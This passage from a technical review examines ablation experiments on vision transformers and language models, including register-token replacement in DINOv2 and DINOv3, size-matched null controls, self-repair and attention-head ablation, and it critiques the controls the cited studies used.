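| DINOv2, shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, unaltered | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| DINOv3, zeroed | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| DINOv3, mean | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| DINOv3, noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| DINOv3, shuffled | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers cut the small DINOv3's classification accuracy by more than half, while no replacement changed any of the small models' scores by more than 0.6 points. In the base models, zeroing similarly lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy from 73.3 to 36.8 percent and its segmentation score from 83.4 to 59.6, while the largest change under any replacement was 0.8 points, in DINOv2's correspondence score. Parodi and colleagues report no replacement results for retrieval. Zeroing lowered the small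 DINOv2's nearly perfect retrieval score by only 0.6 points.

The attention weights changed in a similar way. Parodi and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare them with the weights from the unaltered run. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 after zeroing and 0.001 after mean-substitution. In DINOv2, the values were 0.144 and 0.005. The divergence after zeroing grew from layer to layer, as expected if each block passed increasingly unusual inputs to the next.

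They conclude that these models depend on register activations being plausible, not on the values a register takes for a particular image. They limit this conclusion to tasks that use frozen features and leave open whether it would hold for fine-tuning or image generation. For frozen-feature tasks, the conclusion fits the earlier results from Sun and colleagues, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks.

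### How different one image's registers are from another's

Shuffling is a strong test only if registers differ substantially between images. If every image produced nearly the same four vectors, the mean, the noise and the shuffled registers would all be nearly identical to the originals, and replacing them would hardly change the model's performance. Parodi and colleagues don't report how much the registers vary, but they cite the patch similarities as evidence that the replacements changed the model's internal state.

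This is reasonable for DINOv2, where a similarity of 0.952 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. In DINOv3, 0.998 corresponds to less than 4 degrees. Either the registers barely differ between images, or they differ but barely affect the patch tokens. Only the second case would mean that the model doesn't use register content, because in the first there would be little content to use.

Cosine similarity may also understate the change. If all patch tokens share a large common component, it will stay near 1 even when the part that distinguishes one patch from another has changed a lot. This could be happening in DINOv3, whose 196 patch tokens vary mostly along a few directions (an effective rank of 4.0, compared with 13.5 for DINOv2 without registers). The similarity between patches from unrelated photographs would provide a baseline for comparison.

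Registers must vary somewhat between images, because a probe can decode class from individual registers. But a probe can succeed with very small differences, as long as they are consistent. Darcet and colleagues noticed that register norms cluster at distinct values, unlike those of the outliers. This suggests that each register's norm changes little from image to image, which is weak evidence that the registers themselves vary little.

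Batch composition also matters, as Parodi and colleagues acknowledge, because shuffling preserves whatever the images in a batch have in common. But the mean and noise replacements don't depend on the batch and gave the same results, so batch composition probably doesn't explain the outcome.

### What the probes and controls can support

Parodi and colleagues also don't say whether they trained new probes for each condition or kept those trained on the unaltered features. This matters most for the zeroing result, because the fall to 25.4 percent is weaker evidence that class information was lost if they kept the original probe. For the three replacements, keeping the original probe would be the stricter test, because a new one could adapt to a consistent shift in the features.

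The paper's comparison with the CLS token doesn't work as a control. Replacing CLS with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1 percent, which is chance, and the paper concludes from this that only registers can be replaced without harm. But the experiment also replaced CLS after the last block, where the classifier reads it. The classifier then receives the same vector for every image, so accuracy has to be at chance whatever the network did earlier. No probe reads the registers, so replacing them can't have this effect. A comparable test would replace CLS after each of the first 11 blocks and let the twelfth update it from the patches as usual.

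Another control zeroed four random patch tokens instead of the four registers. Classification fell by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 in the base models, so the presence of four zero vectors is not enough on its own to break the network. But random patches receive much less attention than registers do. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, CLS directs 29.1 percent of its attention to the registers, or about 7 percent to each. The rest is divided among 196 patches and CLS itself, so an average patch receives less than 0.4 percent. Zeroing the four patches that receive the most attention would be a closer comparison.

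Parodi and colleagues also claim that registers protect patch tokens from depending on CLS. Zeroing CLS lowered segmentation by 37.1 points in the small DINOv2 without registers, but by only 0.7 in the version with them. They report mean-substitution of CLS only for classification, so this claim rests on zeroing alone, which their other experiments show to be misleading. DINOv2 without registers may need a plausible CLS token, just as the other models need plausible registers. Repeating the segmentation test with CLS replaced by its mean would show whether the token's content matters.

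### A task that does use register content

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, show that registers carry image-specific information that a separate decoder can use. They froze the encoder and trained decoders to reconstruct the photograph from its output tokens. One decoder received only the patch tokens, and the other also received the four registers. With DINOv2, adding the registers lowered the mean squared pixel error by 3.3 percent.

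They then took a decoder trained with registers, kept each image's patch tokens and changed only the registers. They split the squared error into the part due to the image's average colour and the part that remains once the average colour is removed:

| Registers given to the decoder | Average-colour error (× 10⁻³) | Remaining error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| From the encoder | 0.57 | 12.77 |
| Predicted from the patch tokens | 1.64 | 13.01 |
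| Mean over the training set | 4.51 | 13.54 |
| Predicted ones, shuffled between images | 6.25 | 13.87 |

Substituting mean registers makes the error in average colour eight times as large and raises the remaining error by 6 percent. Shuffled registers do more harm than mean registers, probably because they also supply another image's colours. The researchers also shifted the colours of a photograph, encoded it, and gave the decoder its registers with the patches from the original photograph. The average colour of the reconstruction shifted about half as far as the photograph's had.

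These results don't contradict those of Parodi and colleagues. Drexlin and colleagues changed the registers after the encoder had finished, so their experiment shows that a decoder can learn to use register content, not that the encoder uses it. The decoder's large errors partly reflect its training. A decoder trained without the registers recovered almost as much colour information from the patches alone, so most of that information is available in both the registers and the patches.

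The results make constant registers a less likely explanation for why shuffling has no effect, at least at the last layer of the base DINOv2. They also suggest why content made no difference to Parodi's tasks, since a photograph's overall colour cast hardly matters for recognising or outlining a goldfinch. To test whether the encoder itself uses this content, one could shuffle the registers inside the network and then try to predict brightness or average colour from the CLS and patch tokens.

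### The opposite result from sparse features

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with the same small DINOv2 checkpoint that Parodi and colleagues used. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the registers' activations at layer 8 and had a vision-language model describe the images that activated each feature. The descriptions suggested that register features represent high-level semantic concepts. To test whether these features matter, they encoded a token with the autoencoder, set the five most active features to zero, decoded the result and measured how far DINOv2's representations moved from their usual values.

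| SAE trained on | Fall in similarity, top five features removed | Fall in similarity, bottom five removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches, model without registers | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |

Varma and colleagues conclude from the contrast between 48.17 and 0.31 percent that register features are about 150 times as important as those of outlier patches. But Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the small DINOv2 has no clear outliers. Varma and colleagues count the 2.37 percent of patch tokens with the largest norms as outliers, and every model has such tokens by definition, so their comparison is between registers and a few fairly ordinary patches.

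Comparing the top and bottom features is more informative, because the most active features make up most of what the SAE reconstructs and the least active make up very little. If the damage came from losing the concepts the features represent, removing the top five should do far more harm than removing the bottom five, but the difference was only 1.12 points out of 48.

The near-equality may follow from the design. The method section describes an SAE with a penalty that encourages sparsity, but a summary of the trained SAEs gives a fixed six active features per token. If Varma and colleagues ranked only the active features, the top five are those ranked first to fifth and the bottom five are those ranked second to sixth. The two sets then share four features, and removing either set leaves only one active feature. If they ranked all the features, the bottom five were already zero, so removing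 them changed nothing and the 47.05 percent comes entirely from passing the registers through the SAE.

### The missing reconstruction-only control

An SAE never reproduces its input exactly, so an experiment that decodes an edited set of features makes two changes at once. It removes the chosen features, and it also replaces the rest of the activation with the SAE's approximation. To separate them, a researcher can insert the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with all its features intact. If $D$ is the fall in similarity and $\hat{x}_{-S}$ is the reconstruction without the features in the set $S$, the effect of the features themselves is

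$$D(\hat{x}_{-S}) - D(\hat{x})$$

Another solution is to leave the approximation error out of the experiment. If $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in the decoder, one can subtract the chosen features from the original activation:

$$x_{-S} = x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i$$

Varma and colleagues report neither. Their register reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals, so even with the best possible scaling, the error is at least $\sqrt{1-0.63^2}\approx 0.78$ times as long as the original register. Inserting an error that large at four tokens that attract a large share of attention could well cause most of the damage, even if no feature were removed.

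The SAE for high-norm patches was about equally inaccurate, yet its edits changed the representations by only 0.3 percent. This result agrees with the random-patch control from Parodi and colleagues, in which badly altering a few patches did little harm. The contrast in the table may therefore reflect how sensitive the network is to disturbances at the two kinds of token, regardless of their content.

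If each of the four registers were nearly constant across images, an SAE could devote one feature to each and reconstruct them almost perfectly. The low similarity of 0.63 means that either the registers differ considerably between images at layer 8 or the SAE was badly trained. Measuring the similarity between each register and its own mean would distinguish these explanations and take almost no computation.

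### Two averages, two outcomes

Reconstruction error may explain the results of the SAE experiments, but Varma and colleagues also replaced registers with a mean, without using an SAE. Replacing one register changed the similarity by about 0.01, while replacing two changed it by about 0.50. They infer that the registers form a shared buffer that can lose one register but not two. They think the top and bottom features have nearly equal effects because both edits exceed what the buffer can tolerate.

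In the same checkpoint, Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers with their means after every block, and the patch tokens kept a similarity of 0.959. Zeroing all four lowered the similarity to 0.605, still a smaller change than Varma and colleagues got from averaging two. An average register should disturb the network less than a zero vector, so the two averaging experiments probably inserted different vectors.

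Both groups measured cosine similarity, so a difference in metric can't explain the conflict by itself, although they may have computed it at different points or over different tokens. The layer where the registers are replaced is a more plausible factor. If the replacement happens only at layer 8, later blocks update the mean registers, which may then drift from typical values. Parodi and colleagues prevent this by resetting the registers after each block. However, a single replacement leaves the first layers untouched, so it should normally do less harm.

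The most likely explanation is that the two papers computed the mean differently. Parodi and colleagues used averages for each layer, and the close agreement between their mean and shuffled results suggests that they gave each register its own mean. Varma and colleagues don't specify what they averaged over. If they pooled the four registers, or registers and patches, the result could be unlike any register the network produces, because registers can differ greatly from each other. In the giant DINOv2, for example, Sun and colleagues found extremely large activations in the third register and in no other token. A pooled mean would dilute such values in the register where the network relies on them and add them to registers that normally lack them.

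This could also explain why the collapse came with the second register. When Parodi and colleagues zeroed this checkpoint's registers one at a time, the second had by far the largest effect on attention, with a divergence of 0.062 compared with 0.020 to 0.025 for the others. If Varma and colleagues replaced the registers in order, the collapse may have come from losing that particular register rather than from losing two. Registers do seem somewhat redundant, at least under zeroing. In the base DINOv3, zeroing any single register lowered classification accuracy by at most 1.7 points, while zeroing all four lowered it by 36.5.

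One experiment could settle most of this. It would use the small DINOv2 checkpoint and a single set of images, and replace every possible combination of the four registers (15 in all), once at layer 8 only and once after every block from layer 8 onwards. The possible outcomes for the main replacements are:

| Replacement | If the model needs image-specific content | If it needs only a typical register |
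|---|---|---|
| Each register's own mean | Large drop | Little change |
| The same register from another image | Large drop | Little change |
| One mean pooled over the four registers | Large drop | Probably a large drop |

Replacing the second register alone would test whether the collapse depends on which register is missing or on how many. Inserting the SAE's reconstruction with all features intact would show how much of the 48 percent is approximation error, and adding a scrambled disturbance of the same size would show how much effect any change that large would have. The researchers should report the patch similarity and the accuracy of the original probes, because a representation can change a lot without losing the information a task needs. They should also include a task that depends on colour or lighting. If shuffled registers harmed only that task, the encoder would be using register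 content for the scene's appearance but not for the class of its objects.

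## Separating lost content from the size of the disturbance

When ablating one module lowers accuracy more than ablating another, the first module may have computed something more useful, or its ablation may have caused a larger disturbance or affected a more fragile part of the network. Kousar and Zia's size-matched null is meant to separate these explanations.

### The size-matched null

Let $x$ be a module's output for one image and $\bar x$ its average over a reference set, in this case 256 images. Replacing $x$ with $\bar x$ has the same effect as adding

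$$\Delta = \bar x - x$$

to the residual stream. The size-matched null leaves the module's output in place and adds $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the values of $\Delta$ among the channels, which are the individual numbers in a token. The shuffled disturbance has the same norm as $\Delta$ at every token. Kousar and Zia apply the same shuffle to all images and tokens, and average the results of ten shuffles per module. In a second version, $S\Delta$, each value stays in its channel but has a 50 percent chance of changing sign.

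Suppose a module with four channels produces $(1,1,1,1)$ on average and $(4,1,0,1)$ for the goldfinch photograph:

| | Added to the residual stream | Resulting contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | (−3, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| A shuffled null | (0, −3, 0, 1) | (4, −2, 0, 2) |
| A sign-flip null | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (7, 1, 1, 1) |

All three disturbances have length $\sqrt{10}$. If a later block detects goldfinches by a high first value, the ablation removes that evidence, but neither null does.

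The content effect of block $b$ is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, in percentage points:

$$C_b = 100\,\big(A_b^{\text{null}} - A_b^{\text{real}}\big)$$

If ablating a block lowers accuracy from 80 to 70 percent and the null lowers it to 77, then $C = 7$. $C$ is negative when the null lowers accuracy more than the ablation does.

### Two attention-only models and a hybrid

Kousar and Zia ran the test on DeiT-Small, Swin-T and MambaVision-T, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. DeiT-Small is an ordinary vision transformer with 12 attention layers. Swin-T also has 12, but it restricts attention to windows of the image and merges neighbouring tokens between stages. MambaVision-T combines six attention layers with six Mamba layers, which process the tokens in order and carry information forward in a running state.

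| Model | Average damage per ablation (points) | Largest content effect (points) | Blocks where ablation is worse | Blocks where the null is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −8.75 | 5 | 2 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | −1.25 | 6 | 2 |
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.19 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns count only differences that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

In MambaVision-T, the real and null damage are nearly equal. Ablating the first attention layer of the third stage does 1.13 points of damage, while its null does 1.29. A standard analysis would still rank that layer as the most important, because ablating it does more damage than ablating any other block. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect is −0.016 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The ranking of blocks by ablation damage therefore mostly reflects where the residual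 stream is sensitive to disturbance.

The averages can mislead in the other two models, because positive and negative effects cancel. DeiT-Small's average content effect is only −0.11 points, although single layers differ from their nulls by up to 8.75. Comparing absolute sizes has another drawback, since a block whose ablation costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point unless its null is the more harmful of the two. Kousar and Zia therefore also scale the effects by the damage. If $d_b$ is the accuracy lost by ablating block $b$ and $v_b$ is the sampling variance of $C_b$, the content share $R$ of a model with $n$ blocks follows from

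$$R^2 = \frac{e_1+\dots+e_n}{d_1^2+\dots+d_n^2}, \qquad e_b = \max(0,\; C_b^2 - v_b)$$

The share is 0.91 for DeiT-Small, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.20 for MambaVision-T. MambaVision-T, the hybrid, hardly differs from Swin-T on this measure. It stands out mainly because losing any one block harms it so little.

The apparent content effect also depends on the number of shuffles. In Swin-T's first block, it fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

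### Accuracy, log-probability and rank

Kousar and Zia also computed the content effect for the log-probability and rank of the correct class, measuring rank as $\log(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of classes that score higher. These are the DeiT-Small layers with significant effects on accuracy, counting from 0. A positive $C$ always means the ablation did more harm.

| Layer | Lost to ablation (points) | Lost to null (points) | C, accuracy | C, log-probability | C, rank |
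|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 10.1 | −8.75 | −0.471 | −0.215 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 5.4 | +4.22 | +0.221 | +0.110 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | +2.38 | +0.104 | +0.057 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.1 | +1.30 | +0.057 | +0.033 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.24 | −0.008 | +0.004 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.35 | −0.028 | +0.004 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.98 | +0.001 | −0.055 |

In layer 10, the ablation reduces accuracy more than the null does, but the null reduces the log-probability more. The measures can disagree because log-probability depends on confidence as well as on the order of the classes. Suppose the logits are 3 for goldfinch, 1 for warbler and 0 for sparrow, which gives goldfinch a probability of 84 percent. Halving all three logits lowers that probability to 63 percent, but goldfinch still comes first, so accuracy and rank don't change.

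The rank of the correct class is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the top prediction changes from right to wrong or back, while rank also changes when the correct class slips from second place to fortieth. In Swin-T, 11 of 12 blocks have significant content effects on rank, compared with 8 on accuracy.

In MambaVision-T, nearly every block has a significant effect on log-probability but a near-zero effect on rank. Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks shift the model's confidence without changing its evidence about the class. A researcher who measured only log-probability would have found content effects in nearly every block, even though the model's predictions hardly depend on them.

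### What the first layer does to the content share

DeiT-Small's content share of 0.91 seems to mean that nearly all the damage comes from lost content. But $R$ squares each effect, so a layer raises it equally whether the ablation or the null does more harm. In layer 0 the null costs 10.1 points and the ablation 1.4. This layer alone supplies 74 percent of the numerator and under 2 percent of the denominator. The per-layer results allow a recalculation, in which the variance correction is too small to matter:

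$$R_{\text{all layers}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{102.9}{124.7}} \approx 0.91, \qquad R_{\text{without layer 0}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{26.3}{122.8}} \approx 0.46$$

About half of the headline figure therefore comes from a layer where removing the output did far less harm than a scrambled disturbance did. The content share for rank, 0.97, probably has the same problem, since layer 0 accounts for about 70 percent of its numerator.

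Swin-T's share depends on its last block in a similar way. The null is 1.25 points worse at that block, and excluding the block lowers $R$ from 0.24 to about 0.18. Kousar and Zia also report a share of 0.44 for Swin-T's last two stages, which process tokens at the same resolutions as MambaVision's hybrid stages. Excluding the last block lowers that share to below 0.2.

The 0.91 shows that the direction of a disturbance matters a great deal in DeiT-Small, so size and location alone can't explain the damage. It doesn't show that 91 percent of the damage is lost content. Nearly all the evidence for content-specific damage in this model comes from layers 1 to 3, where the separate ablations caused losses totaling 16.0 points and the nulls 8.1. In layers 4 to 11, the totals were 7.8 for the ablations and 8.3 for the nulls.

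The content lost in those layers is unlikely to be class information, since Krishna Kumar's probes could read class only poorly from the CLS token that early in a similar model. Position is more plausible, because Kousar and Zia average each module's output over tokens as well as images. Their ablation gives every token the same vector, which removes the output's information about location and even the difference between CLS and the patches. Using a separate average for each position would show how much of the content effect depends on the image.

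### What a size-matched null can't rule out

The null may do so much damage in layer 0 because shuffling moves large values into channels that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia give this layer as an example of that risk. They checked for it in MambaVision-T with sign flips, which keep large values in their usual channels, and the results barely changed. They report no sign flips for DeiT-Small, where the check matters most. If sign flips in layer 0 caused a drop of only a point or two, the 10.1-point drop would reflect the shuffling and not the layer's general fragility.

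A content effect near zero means only that losing the content did no more harm than adding the null's noise. The model may still have used the content. The null adds noise to the module's output without removing that output, so a later block can still read the first value of 4 in the goldfinch example. An ablation might cause a 1-point drop because the model lost evidence, while the null causes an equal drop because noise interfered with other evidence.

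A more realistic null would take $\Delta$ from another photograph and rescale it to the right length, which keeps the disturbance within the directions that the module normally produces. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a similar control for sparse autoencoder features in a language model. It adds other features to a control set in random order until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the features under study.

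A control ablation should match the tested one in location as carefully as in size. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), ablating concepts at selected layers of language models beat a control by 41.9 percentage points, but at most a few points of that advantage remained once the control layers matched the selected ones in depth. The original control used a single layer, at an average relative depth of 0.36, while the tested ablation used more layers, at an average relative depth of 0.64.

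### Removing several blocks at once

A single ablation can also understate what a block contributes, because other blocks may supply the same information. Kousar and Zia tested this in MambaVision-T by ablating all six layers of one type together. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points:

| Layers | Sum of six single ablations | Ablated together | Null, separate shuffles | Null, shared shuffle |
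|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Removing the attention layers together does seven times as much damage as we would expect from the single ablations. Some compounding would occur even if the blocks did not compensate for one another, because several small changes to the logits can together change an answer that none of them changes alone. The nulls help separate these two explanations, provided that they reproduce how the disturbances add up. Six disturbances of length 1 that point the same way have a combined length of 6. If each gets its own shuffle, they point in unrelated directions and their combined length is about $\sqrt6 \approx 2.4$. Using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage preserves the alignment of the disturbances.

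As expected, the shared shuffle did more harm than separate ones, but the real ablation did more damage than the shared shuffle, by 12.8 points for the attention layers and 2.1 points for the Mamba layers. The larger MambaVision models gave similar results. For pairs of blocks, alignment explained most of the compounding. Of the four attention pairs with the strongest interactions, only one still did significantly more damage than its shared null.

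These results show that the attention layers together carry content the model needs, even though ablating any one of them has much the same effect as adding noise. The results come from a hybrid model, however, and Kousar and Zia didn't run group nulls on DeiT-Small or Swin-T.

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed groups of modules from several attention-only models. ViT-Base's accuracy fell by 7 points after one block was removed and was down to 3.3 percent after four. The 40-block DINOv2 kept 98.4 percent of its original accuracy after losing ten blocks. Viespoli and Nanni started with the modules that changed their input least, so later removals took out modules that changed it more. ViT-Base's collapse could reflect either the importance of those later modules or the loss of blocks that had been compensating for each other. The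 results can't distinguish these explanations without single ablations of the same blocks and a size-matched null.

One of Viespoli and Nanni's findings shows that damage doesn't simply increase with the amount removed. Removing only the attention from ten DINOv2 blocks left 83.7 percent of the original accuracy, while removing ten whole blocks left much more. An MLP may do harm when it receives tokens that lack the usual attention output. But Viespoli and Nanni ranked blocks and attention modules separately, so the attention modules they removed may have been at different depths from the whole blocks.

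### Self-repair in language models

Researchers have studied compensation most closely in language models, where they call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct word's logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the difference:

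$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require training with missing components.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation. When a head is removed, normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions, including the evidence for the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30 percent of self-repair. A size-matched null probably has the opposite effect, because adding an unrelated vector tends to lengthen the residual stream, and normalisation then shrinks everything else. This might explain why, at layer 10 of DeiT-Small, the null lowers log-probability more than the ablation does but lowers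 accuracy less.

A later component can also seem to compensate for an ablation without acting as a backup. Suppose an early component adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. The drop is smaller only because the later neuron no longer has a signal to counteract.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then set those neurons to a series of values $\lambda$, from $+1$ (normal) through 0 (neutral) to $-1$ (the value for the opposite statement), and measured what each later component $r$ contributed to the answer:

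$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 followed such a line with a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the main neurons in proportion to their signal. No component had to switch on after an ablation. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at intermediate values well. On the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. In the four larger models, though, Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, which may have made opposing ones easier to find.

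Setting a neuron's activation to zero or to its mean also sets $\lambda$, but to a value that differs from prompt to prompt. Two studies that ablate the same neuron in different ways can therefore measure different amounts of self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the compensating components directly, by ablating a known set of heads and checking which other heads become more important. On the same task in GPT-2 small, three heads copy the correct name. Removing them lowered the margin between the correct and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the single ablations added together.

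To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output had been protecting the answer. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the main heads in damage, change in output and depth. Ablating these sets didn't reveal the backups, which suggests that the response depends on which heads are missing rather than on how strongly the model is disturbed.

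The same procedure would work in a vision transformer. A researcher could ablate the attention output of block 8 in DeiT-Small, then measure how much more damage ablating each later block does than it did with block 8 intact. Blocks whose ablation now does more damage would be candidates for joint ablation, with a shared-shuffle null to account for the size of the combined disturbance.

### Ablating a single attention head

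Ablating one head has an additional complication, because the heads' outputs share a final projection. If head $i$ produces $o_i$, the attention module adds

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} W_O^{(i)}\,o_i$$

to the residual stream, where $W_O^{(i)}$ is the part of the projection that handles head $i$. Removing head 3 means setting $o_3$ to zero before the projection, which can change all 768 output channels. Zeroing the third group of 64 channels after the projection removes a piece of every head's contribution instead.

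Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of four words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the two interventions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

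With the correct intervention, Huang picked the five most important heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads.

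The heads' effects on that task are therefore real, but they may not be specific to it. Ablating the same heads also did harm on arithmetic questions, and the difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$). A rerun with 500 examples weakened the evidence further ($p = 0.274$), although the difference was clear in DistilGPT2. Huang used log-probability because accuracy was 99.5 percent on the copying task, where it could barely rise, and zero on arithmetic, where it could not fall. But as the MambaVision results show, log-probability can also fall because the model becomes less confident in general. Reporting the correct word's rank as well would help distinguish this from a loss of content.

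The correlations may not hold for images, but the projection works the same way in a vision transformer, so the same coding mistake would ablate the wrong thing. The mistake doesn't affect Kousar and Zia's results, because they ablate whole attention modules. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) avoids it in CLIP's image encoder by changing a head's attention weights, which act before the projection.

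Matching the controls by layer is probably even more important in DeiT-Small, where ablating a whole attention module lowers performance by 0.6 to 9.7 points, depending on the layer. Ablating five heads from layer 1 could easily do more damage than ablating five random heads simply because of their layer. Huang's controls match the number of heads and their layers, but not the size of the disturbance. To match that too, a researcher would have to measure the size of $W_O^{(i)}o_i$, the head's output after projection, because a head with a large $o_i$ may still add little to the residual stream.

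## Intervening on directions and sparse features

Swapping or ablating a whole token, module or attention head changes every property it encodes, so the result can't show which one mattered. Finer interventions change only part of an activation. They assume that a property occupies one direction in activation space, or a few, and their results can be no more reliable than the method used to find those directions.

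### Changing part of a token

Let $h$ be a token's activation and $\hat w$ a vector of length 1. To remove the direction $\hat w$, a researcher subtracts the token's component along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat w^{\top}h)\,\hat w$$

To swap a subspace between two images, let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. Then

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + VV^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

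has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and the target's everywhere else. Lepori and colleagues swapped colour and shape in this way.

A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate directions. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, setting it to a new value $c$ gives

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Removing one direction from a ViT-B token leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged, but like zero-ablation, it can still create a value that no image produces. Replacing the token's coordinate along that direction with the average makes this less likely.

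### Removing the direction a depth probe reads

*From Edges to Depth* applies direction removal to a supervised ViT-B/16. At each layer, a linear probe predicts the average depth of every patch in photographs of indoor scenes. The experiment removes the probe's weight direction from the tokens and measures the probe's error again. These are the average errors in metres, where layer 0 is the input to the first block:

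| Layer | Unaltered | Probe's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.99 |

Across all layers, removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49 to 165 percent. The paper states that removing random directions raised it by less than 1 percent, but its results show increases of about 9 percent at layer 0 and 1.6 percent at layer 6. It concludes that the network concentrates information about depth in a single direction.

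The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the same probe supplies the direction and measures the damage. The probe predicts $w^{\top}h + b$. Removing the direction of $w$ from $h$ leaves $h'$, for which $w^{\top}h'$ is zero at every token, so the probe predicts the same depth, $b$, for every patch of every image. The error then depends only on how well $b$ fits the data. At layer 6, $b$ was off by 1.31 metres on average, so the best constant would do at least as well. With that constant, the error at layer 5 would have risen by at most 49 percent instead of 162. The differences between layers therefore aren't evidence of where depth is more concentrated, although the paper interprets them that way.

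The random directions are a weak control for a similar reason. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the probe's direction, so removing it hardly changes the probe's predictions. Error rises smoothly under partial removal, which the paper also cites as evidence against circularity, but any probe should show the same smooth rise because partial removal moves each prediction in a straight line towards $b$.

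The test therefore shows where this probe reads depth, but not whether the model uses depth for classification, which the paper lists among its limitations. Testing that would mean removing the direction, running the remaining blocks, and comparing the change in class scores with the change caused by equally large perturbations in other directions. Training a new probe on the altered tokens would show whether they still encode depth linearly. They may well do so, because other directions in a token usually correlate with depth.

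A patching experiment in the same paper has a related problem. For 20 pairs of images with strongly contrasting depths, it swaps only the component along the probe's direction at one layer, then measures how far the predictions of later layers' probes shift. A value of 1 means a complete shift, which the swap guarantees at the layer where it is made.

| Layer changed | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Layer 12 |
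|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.48 | – | – | 0.48 |

The paper infers that later blocks partly recompute depth from the rest of the token, and that the middle layers represent it most stably. But each layer's probe has its own direction. A change made at layer 1 stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it, yet the layer 2 probe detects it only to the extent that the two probes' directions overlap. If their cosine were 0.12 and their weights similar in size, the measured effect would be about 0.12 even if the block had not altered the change. Reporting the cosines between the probes would help distinguish recomputation from differences in probe direction.

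### What sparse autoencoders have found

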